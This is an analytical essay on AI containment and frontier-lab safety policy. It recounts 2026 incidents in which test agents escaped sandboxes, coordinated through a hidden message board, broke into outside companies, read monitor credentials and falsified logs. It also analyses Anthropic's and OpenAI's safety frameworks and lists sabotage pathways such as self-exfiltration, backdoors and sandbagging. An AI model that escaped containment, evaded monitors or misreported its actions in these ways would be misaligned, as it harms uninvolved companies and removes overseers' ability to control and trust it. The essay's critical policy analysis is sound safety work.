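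Yet Stein-Perlman thinks even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, because less careful competitors would move ahead. For similar reasons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at SL4 for the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet it unilaterally. The argument has some force but is also convenient for the companies that make it. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies consider how much risk their models add compared with competitors' models, which could lead them to weaken their own protections if a competitor's are weaker. If they all do this, the least careful company's protections become the standard for the rest.

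Nevo's compromise is to develop the technology now and decide later whether to use it. This seems right for chips and buildings, which take longest and don't slow anyone's research while they are being developed. But Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory close to automating AI research, and they quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that AI may be one or two years from building its own successor. If that is correct, a standard ready in 2028 or 2029 could arrive after the models it was meant to protect.

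Laboratories can start containing the model before they reach SL5. Minimal permissions are part of SL1, and narrow interfaces and two independent layers of security are part of SL3, so laboratories can introduce these measures now. The argument about competitors is also weaker for containment, because a containment failure can force a laboratory to stop its own work, as happened at OpenAI in September 2026.

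## The 2026 breaches: test environments built for a weaker model

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had also broken into real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI's models got past barriers that OpenAI had believed were strong enough. Anthropic and Meta traced their cases to an internet connection that should have been off.

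### What OpenAI assumed

The OpenAI test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it started tens of thousands of agents and let many of them work for days.

The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared service, hosted by OpenAI, that fetched software packages from the internet for them. OpenAI (2026) called this a "highly isolated environment" when it disclosed the breach, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, still described the sandbox as tested and validated. OpenAI also intended the agents to work separately.

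For these sandboxed tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests, which would have stopped the tests, and left out the instructions and automatic reviews that limit what its products do. OpenAI already monitored models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident only implies what kind of adversary the controls were designed for. The controls balanced security against usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". They addressed risks such as uncontrolled network traffic, visits to prohibited sites and poor records of what a model did online. Those are the risks of a model that strays from its task, which is a much weaker adversary than one that attacks the shared service itself with help from hundreds of others.

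OpenAI had some reason to expect an attack, because it had trained the internal research model behind most of it to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, so a forecast based on size would have missed what was different about it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol was safer, because the published figures don't show how many agents ran on each model in total.

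### Two months of warnings

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a message for other agents on the shared service | No known response |
| Late May | Some reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed this and the messages |
| June 27 | Some scanned the internal network, setting off a security alert | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
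| July 4–7 | Their heavy use made the shared service fail | Fixed the flaws it found, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| July 8 | Some regained internet access and started a new message board | No known response |
| July 11–13 | Hundreds took part in breaking into Hugging Face | Didn't know |
| July 19 | Some gained control of part of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
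| July 20–21 | | Linked the activity to Hugging Face, then disclosed it |

The June 27 alert was a missed opportunity. The responders had already found the message board and seen that agents were using the shared service to move around the network, but they advised that nobody needed to stop the test. When the service failed a week later, the leaders of the new investigation didn't know about the message board or what it meant. Rebuilding the service erased the board as a side effect.

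OpenAI handled the July outage as an ordinary security fault. Engineers found a flaw, blocked it, withdrew the stolen credentials and told the software's maker. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company believed it had fixed the problem. That response would have been reasonable for a flaw found by accident, but a model had found this one by searching and could search again when OpenAI restarted the tests. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

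At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A laboratory can't rely on a monitor that the model might be able to switch off, so the monitor needs its own protection.

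OpenAI's first announcement credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The team responded to the July 19 alert, but that alert concerned OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### What the missing safeguards would have changed

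OpenAI later tested what its usual protections would have done. Models working on ExploitGym could be over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when run with the instructions and agent software from OpenAI's products. An automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. The reasoning monitors OpenAI now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

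The monitors' result is encouraging but probably overstates how well they work, because OpenAI tested them on an incident it had already used to improve them. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the June 27 alert did not lead anyone to act.

The hundredfold reduction, which OpenAI calls preliminary, is also less reassuring at this scale. About 700 agents joined the attack, so a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven, and a single agent found the credentials that the others used to get started. The actual number could be higher or lower than seven because agents influenced one another, but better instructions alone wouldn't have been adequate containment.

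Unlike the filters, reasoning monitors only observe the model, so OpenAI could have run them without affecting the scores. Leaving them off saved computing power but didn't improve the measurement.

### What outside investigators found

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. At OpenAI's invitation, they spent six days on its premises studying the agents' messages and reasoning. About 1,200 agents had found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in.

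Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would read their records and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had first said that the models broke in to get the test's answers, but within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer checking their records, so the agents could have handed in their answers without the attack.

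A developer listing a model's likely targets probably would not have predicted this one, which is another reason not to base isolation on a model's intent.

The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined because it might help the group. OpenAI describes one that hesitated because attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused, but this made little difference because so many others carried on.

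Wijk and colleagues believe the group did things that a single agent could not have done, even over a very long run. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Engineers who test a sandbox against one agent at a time will therefore learn little about how well it contains hundreds that share their discoveries.

The investigators also found that in about 7 percent of the records they examined, an agent had made the log show something other than what the agent had done. All the cases they noticed were small experiments. This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their recorded reasoning, so in this case the reasoning would have given a monitor better evidence than the log of actions.

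Wijk and colleagues describe several limits to these findings. OpenAI chose the period they covered, June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreement did not cover the early signs in May, the company's response or the effectiveness of its safeguards, so the investigators did not check OpenAI's claims about what its monitors would have caught. There were also so many records that they had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

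### Anthropic, Meta and Google: tests connected by mistake

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It searched 141,006 test runs and described three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search had missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

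All four cases came from exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were online, and neither company knew. Nobody had checked every connection before the tests or watched the logs while the tests ran. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a fairly slow monitor would have had time to intervene.

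The models behaved differently once they got online. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran. It had reasoned earlier, near the start of the test, that publishing it on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. An internal research model stopped when it realized its target was real.

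Anthropic first considered these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It withdrew that judgment in September, in its alignment assessment of the four cases. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

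Anthropic's tests of its monitors had more mixed results than OpenAI's. New monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behavior. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them, too, to treat the environment as simulated. A laboratory that relies on reasoning monitors therefore needs independent evidence of what its model is connected to, such as a record of network traffic.

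Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the testing contractor, as quoted by Gold in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during another Irregular test, according to Willison (2026). Several developers depended on the same contractor, so a mistake there could expose all of them. A developer can reduce this risk by checking for itself that the contractor's test environments are isolated.

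Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, called OpenAI's case the first publicly disclosed and verified one in which AI models compromised an uninvolved company's systems entirely by themselves. Anthropic's January case and Google's happened earlier but became public later. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion. Before then, a laboratory could have cited a clean record as evidence that its test environments were strong enough, even though nobody had looked for breaches.

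### Competing explanations

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher at IANS Research, strongly suspected "a control failure in OpenAI's red teaming lab" (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for AI developers, saw the incident as evidence that nobody yet knows how to build such agents in a fully safe way.

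Careless configuration explains Anthropic's and Meta's cases well. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) told Meta that such misconfigurations were "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". Careless configuration explains less of OpenAI's case, where the agents had to find previously unknown flaws to reach the internet in July. But OpenAI had chosen to let agents that were supposed to be separate share a service with internet access, and the agents first exchanged messages there without exploiting any flaw. Williams was therefore partly right.

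OpenAI also underrated its models' capability. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts saw the incident as a sign that the models had reached the "critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI couldn't have known the test score in advance, but by the end of June, agents had reached the internet without permission and taken control of the shared service. This was direct evidence of what they could do against this sandbox, and more informative than a test score.

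Underestimated capability was less of a factor in the three cases Anthropic first disclosed, because its models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. But a much weaker model would probably have failed to do anything with the same open connection, so a configuration mistake that was once nearly harmless becomes serious as models improve.

Misaligned behavior contributed to both companies' breaches. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their environment when the proper tools didn't work, and that this probing became more common. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents happened to coincide.

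That description is too kind to OpenAI, because ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate. Similar behavior was fairly common elsewhere. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

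The warnings also did not reach anyone who would act on them. One group saw the agents on the internet in May, on-call staff dismissed an alert in June, and the people who restarted the tests in July didn't understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day says "should have", which seems fairer.

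### What a stricter level would have fixed

The isolation Anthropic had planned for its tests was strong enough. The company believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, but it lacked assurance that they were. Requiring someone to try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each test would probably have exposed the mistake in minutes, with almost no effort.

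OpenAI needed stronger isolation. A containment level designed for a model that can find unknown flaws would have kept the agents away from any shared service with a route to the internet, or put a second, independent barrier behind that service. This would have been inconvenient because some of the work needed software packages, but OpenAI removed the service from that research environment after the breach, so it evidently could manage without it.

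Isolation limits the damage that misaligned behavior can do, but no level of containment would have made the models better behaved. Isolation has to hold against the worst-behaved of thousands of agents. Alignment still affects how much a laboratory can rely on the other layers, because a model that misreads its situation may also mislead the monitor that reads its reasoning.

A stricter level on paper wouldn't have got the warnings to the right people either. OpenAI could have had an excellent sandbox design ready and still not used it, because nobody treated the events of May and June as a reason to change anything. It lacked a trigger based on what agents had done. If unauthorized internet access had automatically paused the tests until somebody reassessed the sandbox, they would have stopped in late May, more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI has since begun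 writing rules on who must respond to such signs and who can stop a run.

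## Anthropic: from fixed safety levels to risk reports

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first frontier safety framework, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards whenever a model crossed a set threshold. In February 2026 it dropped most of these automatic steps, and it now relies mainly on publishing its own assessments of how dangerous its models are.

### Levels and a promise to stop

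Language models in 2023 were mostly chat programs, so Anthropic was writing rules for dangers that didn't exist yet. It used if-then commitments. If a model showed a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards. It called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was the next step up. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

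Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea and later led the policy's rewrite. He explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make companies move faster on safety. A company that has publicly called a model unsafe to train without certain protections has a strong reason to get them ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But the policy had always included an exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the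 same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic also softened some triggers long before 2026. One original trigger was a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, which was about as close to a containment trigger as the policy ever came. In October 2024 Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint" that led to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. The company had decided that this ability, at the level it first considered, didn't justify ASL-3.

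The first policy also required a safety margin. Anthropic's tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below a threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips. After a year, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to show this, and that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions. It replaced the margin with informal estimates. This matters for containment too, because a laboratory that has to choose a sandbox before testing a model needs this kind of forecast.

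### Level 3 as a precaution

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help a person with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so. Biologists follow a similar rule when they handle an unfamiliar virus at the containment level used for its most dangerous relative.

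ASL-3 has one standard for deployment and another for security. Anthropic had outlined its plans for both in October 2024. The deployment plan had four layers of protection against misuse: access rules for different kinds of users, classifiers that immediately block dangerous requests and answers, slower monitoring of what gets through, and a quick response to new jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). To prevent theft of the weights, the security plan was to require several people to approve access to them, allow only approved software on staff computers, and plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

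Earlier in May, Anthropic had narrowed the range of attackers its security standard was meant to stop. The standard now excluded all sophisticated insiders, whereas before it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. In the same note, it observed that the danger from a model able to do AI research generally had little to do with stolen weights, and came from AI systems engaging in "autonomous internal sabotage".

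ASL-3 therefore protects against users and thieves. It would have done little to keep a model inside a test environment, because that was not its purpose.

### Version 3: commitments and recommendations

The February 24, 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The company has revised the text several times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has four thresholds: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The table compares the parts of the old and new texts relevant to containment.

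| | Before version 3 | Anthropic's own plans in version 3.4 | Recommended for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Restricted access to weights under ASL-3 | Keep ASL-3 protections; research stronger security | Internal compartments, restrictions and code review that limit a model's chances of sabotage |
| Monitoring | Access controls and monitoring for internal use | Describe monitoring in risk reports; for the automated research threshold, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs | Monitor or restrict what models do inside the company |
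| Internal deployment | Once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, show how the company has reduced misalignment risks | Publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | A strong argument that models won't carry out sabotage leading to catastrophe |
| Safeguards not ready | Stop, unless competitors' conduct justifies an exception | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | No general rule on pausing |

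Most of the containment measures are in the right-hand column. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation on misaligned models but doesn't guarantee it. For that threshold, it firmly commits only to describing its models, its monitoring and the remaining risk. If the description showed that the isolation was poor, the policy wouldn't require Anthropic to improve it.

The two situations that require a delay are narrow. In one, Anthropic has a model past the automated research threshold, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic has to match them. Neither rule applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which looks like the most likely situation. Anthropic also promises to make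 a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but it doesn't have to delay anything in the meantime.

Version 3.4 has no threshold for hacking ability. The previous policy listed it as a capability under assessment, and version 3 dropped the references to it without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect cyberattacks to be catastrophic. But hacking ability also determines whether a model can break out of a sandbox, so a laboratory could reasonably leave it out of a list of catastrophic risks and still use it to decide how strongly to isolate a test.

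Anthropic now uses the safety levels only as labels for protections already in place. For more capable models, it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make.

Version 3 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress and doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments. It has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system in October 2026, nearly three months early, that was meant to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounties. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a newer goal, a policy proposal on how fast AI development should go. None of the goals in the policy itself is about isolating a model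 under test.

### The model as an adversary

Unlike the older schemes, this framework counts the model as an adversary. Its threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that have broad access to sensitive assets, have some capacity for subterfuge, and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could influence the training of its successors and tamper with evidence about its own safety.

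Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August works this out in detail. It lists eight ways a model could do such harm:

- underperforming broadly on safety research
- undermining particular safety projects
- hiding back doors in code
- poisoning the training data of later models
- copying itself out of the company
- running unauthorized copies of itself inside the company
- undermining research at other AI developers
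- undermining decisions in major governments

Anthropic then argues that the remaining risk is low because current models probably can't do much in secret. They are bad at hiding what they do and at complex reasoning that they don't write down. Testing would therefore probably have revealed serious misalignment that affected many situations. Misalignment that appears only in rare situations is harder to rule out, but Anthropic thinks it would probably catch a model acting on it before the harm became catastrophic. The argument amounts to a safety case, although Anthropic calls it a risk report.

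Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims depend on the claim about secrecy. They would fail if models turned out to be good at acting covertly, a possibility Anthropic lists among the report's limitations. The report also describes a training error that makes the claim about secrecy harder to check. In several training runs, the process that scored a model's work accidentally took the model's private reasoning into account. This affected 5.1 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and smaller shares for other recent models. A model rewarded partly for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes that reasoning less useful to a monitor. Anthropic had thought it had removed nearly all such errors, but then found more.

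The eight pathways also leave out carelessness and honest mistakes, since they cover only deliberate sabotage. In the break-ins during Anthropic's own tests, the models recklessly pursued a task that people had given them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a similar objection in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", even though its argument didn't really account for them.

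### What the reports reveal

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all public models and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than the models in earlier reports. It always includes internal models that do large-scale research without supervision. The report must set out the evidence, the safeguards and their effectiveness, the remaining risk, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage in October 2025 and its first full *Risk Report* in February 2026.

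The August report disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that the company didn't plan to release it and wasn't slowing development in general. Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before using it internally, and first deployed it only in a limited way, where controls were better. This went beyond the policy, whose 30-day rule allows the analysis to come after deployment. But the review was short, consisted mostly of discussions among the main people involved, and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model.

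Automated monitors check much of what models do inside Anthropic and pass the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitoring doesn't cover all staff or all uses. In one case, an employee whom it didn't cover gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of machines. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that ran without monitoring or permission checks. People noticed only because an agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident.

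Anthropic also failed to maintain a safeguard it had firmly promised to keep. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company left its bioweapon filters off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. The filters skipped these conversations, which involved roughly 50,000 people, because of a label meant for internal use. Anthropic also raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". The filters themselves may have worked, but nobody had checked that they were running. The same kind of oversight had left Anthropic's test machines online.

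Anthropic deserves credit for making this information public. Mowshowitz disputes many of the report's arguments and would put the misalignment risk nearer "medium", but still found the report moderately good news overall because the company disclosed embarrassing mistakes it could have kept quiet. Anthropic might never have disclosed them under a policy that required only a safety level and a certificate.

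### Who checks

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide whether the company can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve a report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but doesn't judge whether the safeguards work.

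Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and its public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders and the trust decide whether the omissions are that serious. The trust can also request a review at any time, but it hadn't done so for the August report.

Anthropic has agreed to reviews that the policy didn't require, and not all of them have been favorable. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk in that area. Part of the evidence was a survey about the use of the model. METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and added that people tend to answer such surveys unreliably. Even after taking Anthropic's planned revisions into account, METR found in its *Updated Review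 of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

When the policy requires a review, the reviewers can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had weaker terms. It was based only on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. But a reviewer who sees only the company's written argument can't check whether a sandbox is offline.

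### Why Anthropic dropped the fixed levels

In February 2026 Anthropic said its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends.

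This difficulty is real, but it isn't clearly a reason to drop triggers. A company can set a trigger at the point where it can no longer rule out a danger, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Anthropic judged the cost of ASL-3 reasonable, although it gave no figure.

Anthropic also argued that it couldn't meet the highest levels alone. RAND had judged the strongest protection for weights impossible in 2024, and Anthropic saw little prospect of government action. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to reach, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. The argument is convincing for protection against foreign intelligence services but much weaker for containment. Rivals' behavior doesn't prevent Anthropic from checking that a sandbox is offline or from extending its monitoring to all staff, and neither step would reduce its lead by much.

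Williams and Freund add what may be the best reason, which is that a company has an incentive not to admit crossing a line if it would then have to pause or take on another heavy burden. They would rather have a company that is open about what it won't do than one that keeps a promise on paper and then invokes the exception. They first reacted negatively to version 3, and they still think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also note that Anthropic could have committed to more with little sacrifice, for instance by requiring board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

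The timing gives the critics some support. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3 removed that threshold and the obligation attached to it, and kept only a much higher threshold. But Anthropic continued to do much of the work the obligation had required. It had already decided not to rely on its own judgment that Opus 4.6 fell short, and published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

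Mowshowitz has stopped taking such thresholds literally, and expects any leading laboratory to rewrite a threshold if a model that seems harmless crosses it. Anthropic's response to its test break-ins shows that a laboratory can also act without a threshold. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation, had unreleased models try to escape that isolation, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The policy did not require these steps, and would not have required them before the break-ins, when they could have prevented harm.

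### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic can reach the automated research threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Alternatively, AI progress could become twice as fast as it would be without AI's help and twice the fastest pace Anthropic has seen without that help, with automation plausibly the main cause. For example, if developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double speed, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

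Anthropic clarified this definition in April and revised it in July. The July version makes clear that progress itself must speed up. If AI was doing a great deal of the research but other sources of progress were declining at the same rate, the threshold wouldn't be met. This is an odd threshold for containment, because a model doing most of a laboratory's research has plenty of access it could misuse whether or not progress is accelerating.

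In August, Anthropic judged that it hadn't reached the threshold. Model 2 found the cause of 62.8 percent of a set of difficult problems from the company's past work, and Anthropic thought a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85 percent. On November 10, it declared the threshold met in a filing for its planned sale of shares. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), based this "on what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. On November 9, Anthropic had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold, though the company wasn't certain.

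Both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear whether the rule on outside review applies. That rule depends on a particular model having crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has declared only that its research as a whole has done so. At this point the policy calls for better logging, alignment checks and security research, but no fixed increase in isolation. Anthropic may have found the declaration easier to make because so little follows from it automatically, which would support the argument about incentives.

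Anthropic then went further than its policy clearly required. On November 30 its chief executive announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay behind the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued for slowing down and for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. A pause in releases protects the public from misuse of a new model but doesn't contain a model that Anthropic's own staff are using, and the company expects sabotage to become possible first during internal use.

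## OpenAI: capability thresholds and the rules added after the breach

OpenAI kept the kind of capability threshold that Anthropic largely gave up. In August 2026 it found that a model called Astra might have crossed its highest threshold for hacking, and it slowed the model's development. Its framework called for stronger safeguards at that threshold but didn't specify them. OpenAI wrote most of its current containment rules in the four months after the Hugging Face breach, and announced them outside the framework.

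### High and Critical

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. The framework deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm, each with two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold when it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical threshold when it creates an unprecedented one.

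| Capability | High | What High triggers | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Security controls; protection against misuse before public release | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
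| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

The instruction for Critical in all three rows is that OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It hadn't specified any when it published version 2.

Only the cybersecurity row clearly triggers safeguards against the model itself. Part of OpenAI's reasoning was that a model that can hack and work for long periods without direction might get past the company's sandboxes and monitors. OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk.

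The framework doesn't apply this reasoning to self-improvement. A model doing an engineer's work will usually have broad access to the laboratory's code and machines, yet reaching High for self-improvement triggers only security controls.

OpenAI also studies several abilities that have no thresholds yet, two of which are relevant to containment. The first is underperforming on purpose. If a model might be doing this, testers must find a way around it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. The second is undermining safeguards. If a model at High or Critical is able and inclined to do this, OpenAI's argument for those safeguards must still hold.

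### How sure OpenAI has to be

OpenAI can release a model that reaches its High capability threshold once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, objects that this standard would fit any dangerous capability at any level. The framework lists the kinds of safeguards OpenAI might use but doesn't specify how good the evidence for them must be, and it has no equivalent of the Common Criteria's assurance levels.

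The gap matters most for misaligned models. OpenAI lists several claims that could show such a model is safe enough, and one may suffice for a given route to harm. Some of the evidence for these claims comes from the model's behavior in tests. According to the commentary, a model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur during testing.

Capability tests have a similar problem. OpenAI accepts that a single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, but containment has to withstand the model's full capabilities. The commentary recommends adding a safety margin to the measured result, but version 2 doesn't include one. The commentary also found that version 2 covers capability forecasting less than the original framework did.

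The framework also does not specify which attackers its security controls are meant to stop. It relies on general principles, such as giving each user as little access as possible. According to the commentary, OpenAI should list the attackers it plans to withstand and those it does not.

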